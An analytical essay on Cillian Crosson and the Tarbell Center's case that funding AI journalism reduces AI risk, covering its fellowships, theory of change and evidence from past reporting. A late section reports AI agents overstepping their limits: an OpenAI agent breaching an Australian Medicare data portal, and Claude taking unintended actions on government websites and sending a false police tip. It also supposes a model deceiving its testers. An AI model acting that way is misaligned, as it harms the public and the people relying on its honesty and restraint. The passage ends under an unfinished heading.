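# Cillian Crosson's case that AI journalism matters for AI safety

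## Who is Cillian Crosson, and how did he come to argue for AI journalism?

Cillian Crosson is the founder and executive director of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism ("Tarbell"), a nonprofit that trains reporters to cover artificial intelligence and pays for their placements in newsrooms. He argues that journalism is an overlooked way to reduce the risks of advanced AI. He thinks that few people who worry about those risks become reporters, and that good reporters could lead the public debate, draw attention to policy proposals and hold AI companies to account. He does not seem to have set out this argument at length. Parts of it appear in calls for applications, job advertisements, funding appeals and a couple of press statements, and people who work for him wrote the longest versions.

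The argument grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Nearly everything Crosson has written about journalism appeared on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, where readers vote and comment on posts. His argument relies heavily on two terms familiar to those readers. A problem or a career is *neglected* if it receives little work or money relative to its importance, so that one more person could make a larger difference. A *theory of change* is a step-by-step account of how an organisation's activity is meant to lead to the result it wants.

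### From Training for Good to Tarbell

Crosson studied at Trinity College Dublin, where he wrote a thesis on AI-generated literature, according to the biography in Tarbell's funding appeal for 2024. Charity Entrepreneurship, a programme that helps people start nonprofits, picked him from about 3,000 candidates. In 2021 he founded Training for Good, which prepared people for careers that might do a great deal of good. The biography lists no work as a journalist.

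Training for Good experimented with different programmes in its first year. Crosson, who posts on the Forum as Cillian_, advertised salary negotiation workshops, professional coaching and a contest in criticising EA ideas. In December 2021 he asked Forum readers which high-impact roles effective altruists were failing to enter, and why. The journalism fellowship seems like one answer to that question.

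By November 2022, Crosson and his colleagues at Training for Good had dropped six of their roughly seven programmes. They kept a fellowship that trained people in European technology policy and had so far placed seven of them in think tanks. In a plan published that month, the team wrote that they wanted to see whether the same format would work for other careers. Their first announced attempt was the Tarbell Fellowship, announced in September, which applied the format to journalism.

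The two fellowships later separated. In December 2023, Crosson advertised for someone to take the policy programme into a new organisation called Talos, in Training for Good's *Hiring a CEO and EU Tech Policy Lead*. Conrad wrote in *Talos Network needs your support in 2025* that Talos and Tarbell each had a 2024 budget above $1.5 million, and that Crosson, by then interim director of Talos, was leaving to concentrate on Tarbell. Crosson hoped, in a July 2024 hiring post, that Tarbell would match the Pulitzer Center, an American nonprofit that funds reporting, in size and prestige by 2029. In a 2025 appeal, the Tarbell Center described three programmes besides the fellowship: grants of $1,000 to $15,000 for individual stories, paid residencies for senior writers, and *Transformer*, its own publication about AI.

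### What a fellow receives

The fellowship is still the main programme. Fellows are first trained in how AI works and how governments might regulate it, then receive a stipend and spend about nine months as reporters in an established newsroom, under its editors. The terms have changed from cohort to cohort. Those below come from the calls for applications for 2023 (Training for Good), 2024 (the Tarbell Fellowship), and 2025 and 2026 (Tarbell), and from the Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* page for the round now open.

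| Cohort | Subject | Training | Placement | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Global poverty, existential risks and similar topics | Mentor, expert speakers, two weeks in Oxford | Placements or freelance reporting, no fixed length | Up to $50,000 |
| 2024 | AI | Eight-week part-time course, two weeks in Oxford | Nine months | Up to $50,000 |
| 2025 | AI | Ten-week course, one week in San Francisco | Nine months, extendable to 24 | Up to $50,000 |
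| 2026 | AI | Ten-week course, one week in the San Francisco Bay Area | Nine months | $60,000–$80,000; senior fellows $90,000–$110,000 |
| 2027 | AI | Three months, full-time and mostly remote, with a one-week summit | Nine months, extendable by a year | $75,000–$120,000; senior fellows $115,000–$135,000 |

More than 950 people applied for the first cohort. Crosson counted seven fellows in the call for 2024, while the appeal for that year mentions five full-time fellows, probably because the other two worked part-time. Three of the five went to *TIME*, one went to the magazine *Coda*, and one freelanced for the *New Yorker*. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* (2025) also counts seven fellows in 2024, and 16 in 2025.

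When Training for Good advertised for staff in August 2023, Crosson originally expected to pay fellows for six months and newsrooms to pay for the remaining three to six. A month later, the call for applications offered a stipend for the whole placement, and Tarbell has paid for full placements since. Outside critics later emphasized this arrangement.

### The portfolio argument

Crosson did not mention AI in the first call for applications, in September 2022. He invited early-career journalists who wanted to cover subjects affecting billions of people, and named global poverty and existential risks (dangers that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects). He expected fellows to bring an "impact-focused perspective" to major newsrooms, but made almost no argument beyond that.

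The reasoning came two months later, in the November plan. The EA Forum lists Crosson, the organisation's account and two other users, Steve Thompson and Jan-Willem, as its authors, so the argument is not his alone. They asked readers to imagine an ideal distribution of effective altruists across careers, as an investor might imagine an ideal spread of assets. On this view, the main question about a career is whether the movement has too few people in it compared with that ideal. A career can therefore be less valuable than policy work on average and still be the better choice for the next person.

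They gave three reasons for this view. The first was diminishing returns. If a few hundred capable people already work on a problem at think tanks, the next one probably adds less than the first few did, and might add more in a less crowded field. The second was uncertainty. Nobody knows which careers do the most good, so they saw value in sending some people down an untried path and letting everyone learn from the result. If the policy fellowship drastically outperformed the journalism one, they might prioritize policy in future. The third was personal fit, since someone who would make a mediocre policy analyst may make an excellent reporter.

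This is a sensible argument for spreading people across careers, but it would support any promising career that effective altruists avoid. The case for journalism in particular also depends on journalism doing a lot of good. The plan has only a few lines on that, which say that journalists can encourage good policies, hold powerful people to account in public and move readers to act. The authors asserted that journalism was underrepresented and expected it to remain so, but they did not estimate how many effective altruists worked in it or how many should.

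Some of their other reasons concern the organisation more than the profession. They chose careers that are hard to enter, on the theory that a paid placement matters most where the door is narrow. They thought that direct placement removes steps from the theory of change, since a trainee who already sits in a newsroom has fewer chances to drift off than one who has merely taken a course. They expected to know within about six months whether fellows were getting job offers. And they believed that running such a programme well did not require expertise in the career itself. It required finding good candidates and persuading outlets to take them, and they rated themselves highly at building partnerships. That helps to explain how a founder with no evident newsroom background came to start a journalism fellowship. (Tarbell has since hired people who do have one, including a former Bloomberg managing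 editor and a former news editor of *The Economist*.)

### From global poverty to artificial intelligence

In November 2022 the fellowship still covered global poverty, animal welfare and existential risks. The August 2023 hiring post, by contrast, describes all of Training for Good as directing people into careers that reduce risks from advanced AI, with journalism and European AI governance as the two current examples.

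Crosson reused the portfolio argument in that post almost word for word. In 2022 he had written about the ideal distribution of talent within the effective altruism community, but in 2023 he left out the mention of the community. He also changed whom the fellowships were meant to serve, from a growing number of people interested in effective altruism to a growing number interested in working on AI. The reasoning about diminishing returns, uncertainty and fit did not change, because it had never depended on the subject.

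Crosson came closest to explaining the change in the September 2023 call for applications. He called AI one of the key challenges of the century and named three dangers: researchers could lose control of advanced systems, malicious people could turn them into weapons, and a flood of persuasive misinformation could undermine democracy. He wrote that these issues get much less attention than their importance warrants. This is a reason to cover AI, but he gave no reason to stop covering poverty. The appeal for 2024 doesn't give one either. It keeps the old mission of supporting journalists who work on "the most pressing global problems" and announces that the organisation will focus exclusively on AI that year. The organisation has kept that exclusive focus ever since.

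In the September 2023 call, Crosson also claimed that the public gives too little attention to the risks of AI, and that people who want to reduce those risks give too little attention to journalism. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, newspapers might cover AI risk heavily even if nobody from the AI safety world worked at one. The second claim applies the portfolio argument to AI safety instead of effective altruism, and it is the one he used to recruit.

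Tarbell made a further claim as it began raising money for reporting grants. In *Fund in-depth reporting on AI and its impacts*, it estimated that only a few dozen reporters anywhere covered AI full-time, and argued that the economics of news leave little money for investigating AI companies. This claim concerns a shortage of reporters in general, whatever they think about AI risk. Tarbell's calls for applications later shifted the same way. For 2025, it wanted people "concerned about the potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence" and repeated its claim that people who want to reduce those risks neglect journalism. For 2026, it dropped that claim and wanted people thinking deeply about transformative AI, meaning AI capable of changing society on the scale of an industrial revolution.

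### Who has actually made the case

In the September 2023 call, Crosson wrote that he thought many more people should consider journalism, and that he expected to publish "a more detailed post on this in the near future". He seems never to have done so. A May 2025 list of his Forum posts shows only two posts on European AI policy and two hiring notices after September 2023. When Tarbell opened applications for 2026, it referred readers who wanted the in-depth argument to a post by a colleague.

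He also does not appear to have made the case in a talk or on a podcast. Daniel Filan's podcast covered AI journalism and Tarbell in *38.4* (Filan, 2025), but the guest was Shakeel Hashim, then Tarbell's grants director. Crosson's statements to the press are brief and defensive. In November 2025 he told the Washington Examiner that Tarbell is independent of its donors and that fellows and newsrooms are independent of Tarbell. A few weeks later, when OpenAI's complaint about a story by a Tarbell fellow became news, Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, quoted him at slightly greater length. Crosson said that AI companies are becoming some of the most powerful entities on the planet and that investigating them is "exactly what journalists should be doing". This statement reads as a defense of ordinary accountability reporting and does not mention catastrophe, which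 was central to what he told the Forum in 2023.

That leaves only a few texts with Crosson's name on them: the 2022 and 2023 calls for applications, the jointly signed plan, the hiring posts and the press statements. Since January 2025 the Tarbell Center has had its own Forum account, which it used to post the calls for 2025 and 2026. The funding appeals are also written on the organisation's behalf. They contain more argument than anything Crosson signed, especially the 2025 appeal, which lists what could go wrong without strong AI journalism. As executive director, Crosson presumably agrees with the appeals, but someone else may have written them.

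Two of his colleagues have argued at greater length, both in a personal capacity. The first is a Forum user called michel, who had recently joined Tarbell and in early 2025 posted *The Case for Journalism on AI*, warning that colleagues had not reviewed it and might disagree. It is the closest thing to the post that Crosson promised. Michel described several ways reporters can influence how AI develops, with published articles as examples, and argued that journalism is neglected. People in AI safety who would suit journalism have mostly gone into policy or technical research, michel wrote, and as a result grantmakers value one more AI journalist above one more researcher in either field. That is a much bolder claim than the 2022 plan made, which was only that journalism was underrepresented.

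The other colleague is Sawyer Bernath, Tarbell's operations director, who previously ran the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports academic researchers. His October 2025 post, *Some personal thoughts about working at Tarbell*, is partly a job advertisement. Crosson asked him to write it but did not review it before publication. Bernath explains why newspapers matter when so many people get their news from podcasts and video, which Crosson had not addressed. He argues that podcasters depend on reporters to establish what happened.

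Bernath also described Tarbell's purpose differently from Crosson, who in 2023 had wanted a community of journalists who could "focus the collective conversation on the most important risks from AI". Bernath wrote that Tarbell is not an advocacy organisation and often funds reporting that its staff disagree with or do not consider the most important. He added that if Tarbell filled newsrooms with believers in existential risk and had them all write about superintelligence, people would rightly accuse it of manipulating the press.

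## How is better journalism supposed to reduce AI risk?

Nobody at Tarbell seems to have set out the argument step by step. Crosson's 2023 call for applications contains some of it, and Tarbell's funding appeals contain more. Put together, they come to something like this:

1. Advanced AI may pose catastrophic risks.
2. The size of those risks depends on decisions by governments, companies and the public.
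3. Good decisions depend on accurate information.
4. Newsrooms will not supply enough of that information unaided.
5. Reporters with training and funding can supply more of it.

If all five claims are true, then training and paying reporters should make a catastrophe somewhat less likely.

The Tarbell Center words the opening claim differently for different donors. In 2025 it wrote on Manifund, a funding site popular with effective altruists, that advanced AI could arrive in 5 to 20 years. Its examples of danger were bioterrorism, loss of control over AI systems and mass unemployment. Its page for the same campaign on a general donation site started with existing harms, such as deepfake nudes, biased algorithms and scams. Pandemics and extinction came later, and Tarbell acknowledged that the companies' talk of matching human abilities "may simply be marketing hype". The rest of the argument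 also applies to ordinary harms, so a donor who doubts that AI could kill everyone can still accept it. But that donor has less reason to rank journalism alongside research on preventing catastrophe, as Crosson does.

The claims about decisions and information get the least support. Tarbell wrote on the general site that people are now deciding who builds AI, who benefits and how to limit the risks, and need better information to do so, but it offered little else to support these claims. Bernath, Tarbell's operations director, declined to spend much time on why the public needs to hear about AI, and pointed out that many other organisations had come to the same view.

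### Three routes and four failures

In the 2023 call for the Tarbell Fellowship, Crosson wrote that journalists can help by leading the public debate on AI, drawing attention to particular policy proposals and safety standards, and publicly holding the major AI companies to account. He did not explain how each would work, but the mechanisms are easy to guess. Voters who read about a danger may ask politicians about it, and legislators are more likely to take up a proposal that people have heard of. Companies may also behave better if they fear embarrassment.

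Drawing attention to policy proposals is an odd job for a reporter. Campaigners do it to win support, but a reporter who explains a proposal well may give its opponents their best arguments. In 2025, the Forum user michel, who manages Tarbell's reporting grants, described a more natural version, in which reporters examine draft rules for loopholes and unintended effects that legislators can then fix in time.

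When Tarbell listed what would go wrong without strong AI journalism, in the 2025 Manifund appeal, it left out promoting policy proposals altogether. It predicted four failures:

| Without strong reporting | Who must learn what | What they must then do |
|---|---|---|
| Companies ignore their voluntary commitments | Customers, employees and legislators must learn that a company has not done what it promised | Press the company to comply, or turn the promise into law |
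| Companies lobby out of sight | Legislators and voters must learn who pays for a campaign and whether its claims are accurate | Discount the campaign when they vote |
| People miss warning shots | Officials must learn that a small incident points to a larger danger | Investigate, and require a fix before something worse happens |
| Decision-makers lack information | Policymakers and company employees must learn what AI can do and where it could go wrong | Take the risk into account when they regulate or build AI |

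Most of the right-hand column is inference. Tarbell described the missing information and some of the people who need it, but wrote very little about what they should do with it.

A voluntary commitment is a safety promise that no law requires. Tarbell meant the frontier safety policies in which companies describe the dangerous abilities they will test for and the precautions they will take. Its examples of lobbying were the fight over SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models, and Leading the Future, a political fund that supports the AI industry. A warning shot is an early, limited incident that gives evidence of a larger danger. The general problem is that decision-makers lack information, and the other three failures are arguably cases of it.

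These tasks call for different kinds of reporter. An experienced political journalist can trace the money behind a lobbying campaign without knowing how a language model works. Recognising a warning shot is much harder, because if a model deceives its testers, a reporter has to judge whether that reveals a dangerous tendency or a badly designed test, and could easily get it wrong in either direction. So the case for teaching reporters about AI depends heavily on the need to recognise warning shots, while investigations of companies and lobbyists mostly need time and money.

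In October 2026, Tarbell announced a fund of at least $10 million for newsrooms and new media ventures, to spend by the end of 2027. A year earlier, it had planned a pilot of $500,000. *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026) lists the fund's priorities. They include accountability reporting on frontier AI companies, investigations into lobbying and campaign finance, incident reporting, and explainers. These four closely match the four predicted failures. The priorities also include AI policy, China, the labour market and AI's potential to transform society.

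### A company breaks its promise

Suppose an AI company promises in a published safety policy to test whether each new model can help someone make a biological weapon, and to hold back any model that can until safeguards are ready. Then a competitor announces a launch. The company's managers release their own model with the tests half finished and tell nobody outside the company.

The argument applies only if the breach is dangerous. If the model is too weak to help anyone make a weapon, the managers have behaved badly but nobody is less safe. If it is strong enough, what happens next depends on people's decisions. The managers could withdraw the model, large customers could refuse to use it, and legislators could make the tests compulsory. But customers and legislators cannot react to a breach they have never heard of, and the managers have little reason to admit it.

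An ordinary technology desk has a few hours to cover the model on launch day. Its reporter describes the price and the new features and compares the model with the competitor's. An uneasy employee knows about the tests but does not know a journalist who would see why they matter. But a Tarbell fellow has read the safety policy and notices that the company's report on the model omits a test the policy requires. The fellow finds the employee, obtains documents and spends three weeks on the story with an editor and a lawyer before the newspaper publishes it.

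Even after all five steps of the argument have gone as Tarbell hopes, the model is still on the market, and somebody with power over the company has to act, perhaps a legislator who calls a hearing or a customer who threatens to cancel a contract. The action also has to work, which means the company finishes the tests, finds the dangerous ability and adds effective safeguards. The fellow must notice the omission, the employee must talk, the newspaper must publish, somebody must act, and the action must work. If each of these had a 70% chance once the previous one had happened, all of them would happen about one time in six.

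One in six would be an excellent return on a reporter's salary if it prevented an attack. The fellow may not need to write the story, because managers may finish the tests if they expect a competent reporter to check their work. This deterrence could be the most valuable effect of accountability reporting, though outsiders would find it very hard to observe. But the same fear could lead managers to make the policy vaguer. Reporters can't catch a company breaking a promise it never made, so pursuing broken promises may end up punishing the companies that made specific ones.

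### Why newsrooms fall short

In the Manifund appeal, the Tarbell Center blamed gaps in AI coverage mainly on a lack of money. Most news outlets lack reliable revenue and don't have enough time for investigations. Editors with few staff concentrate on the day's news. Even a technology desk that follows AI closely tends to choose model releases and funding deals over slower developments. Very few reporters cover some subjects, such as technical research and policy in China.

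Tarbell also blamed many journalists' doubt that transformative AI could arrive within 20 years or endanger society. It thought a key reason for this doubt was that few of them had studied the evidence. Shakeel Hashim, then its grants director, was more sympathetic. He told Filan in late 2024 that the scepticism was "very justified", because technologists have so often promised to change the world and failed. He wanted reporters to ask what transformative AI would do to the economy, politics or the climate if it came, which they can do without believing that it will. Neither Hashim nor Tarbell cited a survey of journalists' opinions, and those opinions may well have changed since.

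It matters which cause is larger, because a stipend addresses a lack of money, while a course might address disbelief. Hashim told Filan that the main problem was funding. He thought plenty of people were willing and able to do good work on AI, but nobody had the money to support them. If he was right, the fellowship's stipend does more than its training. By September 2026, Tarbell was describing the fellowship in similar terms. *Tarbell Center fellowship applications are now open* (Roush, 2026) gives the goal as providing newsrooms with the capacity to cover AI.

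The money problem has got worse. RBR's *Shrinking Newsrooms Push Journalists Deeper Into AI Adoption* (2026) covers a survey in which Cision, a public relations software company, questioned 1,899 journalists in 19 markets. Job cuts across radio, television, newspapers and digital media rose 18% in 2025. In the survey, 49% of the journalists named a lack of resources as a main professional challenge, up from 29%.

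These figures describe journalism as a whole, though, and AI may be an exception. Michel wrote that AI is one of the few subjects on which newsrooms are trying to expand their coverage, which makes AI journalism look less neglected than other kinds. It also means that a Tarbell placement might not add a reporter. An editor who was about to hire an AI reporter could take a free one from Tarbell instead, which would only save the newsroom a salary.

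### How many AI reporters are there?

Hashim gives the most specific estimate. According to Michel's February 2025 post, he puts the number of journalists covering AI worldwide at about 20 full-time and roughly 100 part-time, not counting Tarbell's fellows. Michel does not explain how Hashim arrived at these figures.

Twenty seems low, since seven outlets with three AI reporters each would exceed it, and Hashim himself told Filan that the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* all had people dedicated to AI. Perhaps he was counting only reporters who cover nothing but AI, or only those he knew of in the English-language press. If the figure was right, Tarbell's 16 fellows in 2025 increased the number of full-time AI reporters in the world by 80%.

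There does not seem to be a newer count, and the estimate is probably out of date. The Tarbell Center now lists NPR, CNBC, *USA Today*, *Fortune* and *Scientific American* among its partner newsrooms. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long-running AI newsletter, was already doubtful about the shortage in November 2025, when he reviewed the Tarbell Center for donors. He wrote that there was more technology reporting every day and that he never lacked material. He was unsure whether the field needed more investment, but he thought journalism in general needed to be better and was fine with Tarbell receiving much more money.

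Mowshowitz was talking about the amount of coverage, while Tarbell worries mostly about its depth. Both could be right, because a hundred reporters could write about the same model launch without any of them reading the safety policy. A shortage is therefore more plausible in slow, expensive investigations than in AI news generally, and counting reporters would not show whether one exists.

### Is a journalist worth more than a researcher?

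Michel's claim about grantmakers' preference for journalists probably comes from *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*. A blogger asked readers with experience in alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), and especially in grantmaking, how they valued different goods. Of the 61 people who replied, the blogger kept 50 and disqualified the rest, mostly for failing a comprehension check.

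Respondents measured everything against one extra technical researcher graduating from a training programme such as MATS, which prepares people for careers in alignment. A commenter calculated from the results that respondents valued a typical AI journalist at 1.2 times a typical technical researcher and 1.7 times a typical policy person. So michel's claim has a basis, but it is overstated. Not all the respondents were grantmakers. They also compared journalists with a typical graduate of the programme, while michel's claim is about the next person to enter each field. That difference matters because the argument that journalism is neglected is about the next person.

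The comparison with policy is especially unreliable. Another commenter objected that the survey described the ordinary policy person as far less qualified than the technical researcher, which could explain much of the gap. Others asked whether "creating" a journalist meant retraining someone or producing a whole career. The blogger recommended the results only as "a very rough starting point".

The survey's median respondent also valued one technical researcher as much as $125,000 given to a good grantmaker, which implies that a journalist is worth about $150,000. Salaries for the next round of fellows range from $75,000 to $120,000, not including what Tarbell spends on teaching and staff, and some fellows will not stay in journalism. The survey's answers varied too widely to support a real calculation, but taken at face value they suggest that a fellowship is a reasonable use of money, though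 not an obvious bargain.

### Why newspapers?

Tarbell has mostly put its reporters in established newsrooms, although many people now get their news elsewhere. Bernath defended this choice in *Some personal thoughts about working at Tarbell*, writing that people can learn about an event in three main ways. They or their friends can witness it, though this is true of few events. A company or government can announce it, but usually for its own purposes. A professional reporter can also check what happened and publish it.

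Bernath thinks this last method gives people a shared reality. Supporters and opponents of Donald Trump may distrust each other's newspapers, but if a major paper reports an earthquake, nearly all of them will believe it happened. He considers this trust rare in human history and worth using. CNTI's *AI Literacy & Communication* offers some support for the idea that the news still reaches people on subjects like AI. It describes news reports as one of the primary ways adults learn about new technologies.

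Bernath said in a footnote that his claim about people believing newspapers applies to reports of specific events, and much less to analysis or the framing of a story. The claim therefore supports some of Tarbell's aims better than others. A newspaper can establish for nearly everyone whether a company skipped a safety test, but readers have less reason to defer to it on whether AI might escape human control, because that is a matter of judgment.

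Bernath thought somebody should certainly make videos about AI, but not Tarbell. A year later, Tarbell's new fund gave the larger of its first two grants, $480,000, to *Machine Gods*, a twice-weekly video show by the technology journalists Casey Newton and Kevin Roose, made in partnership with NPR. The other grant, $250,000, went to an NPR reporting team. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) described the fund as covering both mainstream and independent journalism. Newton and Roose are experienced reporters, so the grant to their show fits Bernath's view that reporting comes first, but it doesn't fit his description of where Tarbell puts its money.

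### The weakest links

The argument is weakest on what happens after a story is published. Tarbell explains at length why newsrooms lack reporters but says very little about why a good story would change what anyone does. Readers may be alarmed for a week and then forget. A legislator may agree that a company behaved badly but have no law to enforce or lack the votes to pass one. Voluntary commitments are a particular problem because a newspaper can embarrass a company that breaks them but cannot force it to comply. Reporting probably works best when someone already has the power and a motive to act and lacks only the facts.

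People may also act unwisely. Legislators who respond to a scandal often want to act quickly, and a dramatic incident may lead them to regulate a minor danger while ignoring a larger one. Tarbell would presumably answer that expert reporters make this less likely because they can tell which incidents are signs of serious danger, so their reporting should improve the response as well as prompt it. That is plausible, but legislators may react to the headline without reading the article.

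Coverage could even increase the risk. Tarbell wants newsrooms to treat AI with at least the urgency of climate change. News that carbon dioxide is dangerous leads hardly anyone to produce more of it. But an AI system powerful enough to threaten the world would also be a very powerful product, so investors may read a story about one as a reason to buy shares, and a government may read it as a reason to build such a system before its rivals do. Accurate reporting on China, one of the new fund's priorities, could slow a race between the US and China if Americans overestimate Chinese progress, or speed one up if they underestimate it.

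## What evidence is there that the argument holds?

Crosson's argument depends on the claim that reporting on AI changes what people and institutions do. Some good examples support this, though few of them seem to involve Tarbell. The argument also depends on the claim that Tarbell's training and money produce better reporting. The evidence for that is thin, and most of it comes from Tarbell itself.

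Most of the examples come from michel's 2025 Forum post, which cites four cases where something happened after publication. These cases can show that a story sometimes leads to change, but not how often, because nobody has listed the investigations that changed nothing.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI made departing employees sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Even admitting the agreement existed would violate it, according to the Vox passage quoted in Willison (2024). Employees who refused to sign, or who signed and then spoke out, could lose all the equity they had earned, which was likely worth millions of dollars.

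OpenAI reacted within days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised on the Saturday and wrote that he was "genuinely embarrassed", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). He also said he had not known about the threat to people's equity. Vox then obtained documents that, according to Gizmodo, Altman and other executives had signed. On 23 May the company wrote to former employees that it would not cancel anyone's equity. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that it also released most of them from their agreements not to criticise the company, except where the promise was mutual.

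This is the best documented of michel's cases. However, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told employees that his team had noticed the problem about a month earlier, according to a Vox passage reposted by the blogger Hasnain. If he was right, OpenAI might have dropped the clause anyway. But the clause dated from 2019, and OpenAI wrote to its former employees only after Vox had published. Vox's reporting almost certainly sped up the change and probably made it more generous.

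It is less clear that the change made AI safer. It could do so by freeing former employees to warn the public about real dangers. The following month, a group of OpenAI whistleblowers published an open letter, but Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found little substance in their accusations. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, made only one specific complaint in the accompanying press coverage, that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. Platformer thought other agreements might still be keeping the group quiet, so Vox may have removed only one of several obstacles to speaking out.

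### A newspaper essay and the UK taskforce

Michel's most ambitious example is an April 2023 essay in the *Financial Times* by the technology investor Ian Hogarth. Hogarth warned that companies were racing towards "God-like" AI, which could in the worst case destroy humanity. Michel wrote that the essay reportedly helped create the political will for the UK's Frontier AI Taskforce, which later became the AI Safety Institute.

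The dates do not fit that version. The government had already announced the taskforce in March, according to its 24 April press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*. At the time, ministers mainly wanted to build national AI capability and get AI into public services. They mentioned safety often, but largely as a way to win the trust that adoption would require. The emphasis changed in June, when they made Hogarth the chair and announced, in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, that the taskforce would lead "vital AI safety research". *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation, also links his appointment to a shift towards safety.

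So the essay did not create the taskforce, but it may have helped to turn it towards safety, and it may have helped Hogarth get the job. Even this weaker claim has several rivals:

- Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who advised the prime minister, helped to design the taskforce that spring, according to TIME. An article on Magzter describes how he had arranged for Rishi Sunak to meet Sam Altman before Sunak even became prime minister.
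- Sunak was worried by May 2023 about a declaration comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war, which the heads of three leading AI companies had signed. This account comes from TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025).
- Hogarth was already well known in the field. He had invested in more than 50 AI companies and co-written an annual report on AI for six years, as TIME's *Ian Hogarth* (2023) notes.

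If the essay deserves even a small share of the credit, it may be the most valuable article michel cites. The institute had £100 million of public money and by January 2025 had tested 16 models, at least three of them before launch, but TIME's reporter thought it had not yet proved that its tests made AI systems safer. The example is also awkward for Tarbell, because Hogarth was a wealthy insider writing an opinion piece, and a training course for early-career reporters is unlikely to produce many people like him.

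### Euractiv, 404 Media and NBC News

The case of Euractiv, a news outlet that covers European Union politics, is much harder to check. Michel credits its detailed coverage of the EU AI Act negotiations with helping policymakers see why the law should not exclude general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and says this "may have played a key role" in the final text. That is possible, since negotiators read the specialist press. But Michel names no negotiator who changed position because of an article, and no clause that would have been different without one. Negotiators also hear from lobbyists, researchers and each other, so separating Euractiv's influence from theirs would require testimony from someone who was present at the negotiations.

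404 Media's investigation had a more concrete result. The technology site revealed that people were using an AI platform, funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, to generate images that might count as child pornography. Michel reports that a cloud computing provider then stopped working with the platform, and that the story contributed to wider action across the industry. The provider could act at once and had a strong reason not to be associated with such images, so its decision is easy to explain. The claim about wider action is vague. Neither effect is much evidence of how companies would respond to a story about a less visible danger, such as a skipped safety test.

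Tarbell did pay for the reporting in a later case. In autumn 2025, NBC News published a story by a Tarbell fellow about OpenAI's legal threats against nonprofits critical of it. Krietzberg (2025), in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*, described an earlier viral post by one of those critics, Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the AI safety nonprofit Encode. In August, OpenAI had served one subpoena on Encode and another on Calvin personally. Calvin called this intimidation. According to The Decoder, Kwon replied that the subpoenas were part of OpenAI's legal dispute with Elon Musk.

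The fellow's contribution was therefore to show that OpenAI had treated several organisations this way, and to bring it to a much larger audience. This is the kind of accountability reporting Tarbell wants. But Tani mentions only one reaction from OpenAI, a private complaint about who paid for the story, and doesn't mention any change in how the company treats its critics.

### What a newsroom experiment found

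Cases like these always leave doubt about what caused what. An experiment can remove much of that doubt, and there is a very good one, although it did not involve AI. For *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (2017), King, Schneer and White spent nearly five years persuading American news outlets to let them decide when certain stories would run. They recruited 48 outlets, most of them small, and 33 took part in the main experiment.

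For each trial, the researchers chose a policy area, such as immigration or climate, and a group of two to five outlets willing to cover it. The outlets agreed on a narrower subject and each prepared an article. The researchers then found two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news, and chose at random which week the articles would appear. In the other week the outlets carried on as usual. The researchers compared the number of Twitter posts about the whole policy area in the two weeks. They ran 35 trials between October 2014 and March 2016.

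| Measure | Effect of the articles |
|---|---|
| Posts on the first day | Up 19.4% (about 4,400 posts) |
| People posting on the first day | Up 23.9% (about 3,300 people) |
| Extra posts over the week | 13,166 |
| The same extra posts, compared with one average day | 62.7% |
| The same extra posts, compared with the whole week | 10.4% |
| Balance of opinion in the posts | 2.3 percentage points towards the articles' view |

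Discussion rose by about a fifth on the first day, and the effect had roughly vanished by the sixth, though the 62.7% in the paper's abstract is easy to misread as a rise that lasted all week. This is still a lot of discussion from about three small outlets, and larger ones may have more influence. The researchers also found that discussion of water policy more than quadrupled for a day after a *New York Times* story about fracking and drinking water, although they did not randomise anything in that case.

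The study supports one of the earliest steps in Crosson's argument. It shows that articles can cause people to talk about a policy area, and that the effect is similar for Democrats and Republicans. The researchers did not measure whether any legislator or company behaved differently, and they cautioned that the shift in posted opinions need not mean that anyone had changed their mind.

There are also reasons to expect a weaker effect from a typical Tarbell story. The outlets in the experiment published together, mostly in quiet weeks, while a fellow normally publishes alone and competes with the day's other news. The effect also faded within a week, while a bill can take months to pass, so the conversation a single article starts may end long before anyone votes. In that case, steady coverage would matter more than any one scoop.

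### Who found the warning shots?

Tarbell warned in its 2025 appeal that, without expert reporters, people would miss warning shots. Some incidents from the following year can be used to test this claim. Fortune reported that by mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving, including one in which an agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. On 9 October, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies.

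In these cases the companies published the evidence themselves. Reporters would have struggled to find it first, because the records of what an agent did are mostly on a company's own computers. Without a leak, even excellent technical training wouldn't help a journalist discover such an incident. This counts against the idea that journalists will be the ones to spot warning shots, at least while companies are willing to disclose them.

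Reporters can still ask why disclosure took so long. The Medicare breach happened in June, but the Australian government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age. Claude also sent a false tip about unsolved murders to the Philadelphia police, who complained publicly about a two-month delay in detecting and reporting it. Reporters need persistence more than technical knowledge to ask about delays. Expertise should help more in judging which of OpenAI's 19 cases are alarming, but nobody seems to have checked whether specialist reporters judged them better than general reporters did.

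The effect of the coverage is also hard to determine. Information Age reported in November that Australia was planning a crackdown on AI, but a government that learns of a breach in its own health system has good reason to respond even without press coverage.

### What Tarbell's fellows went on to do

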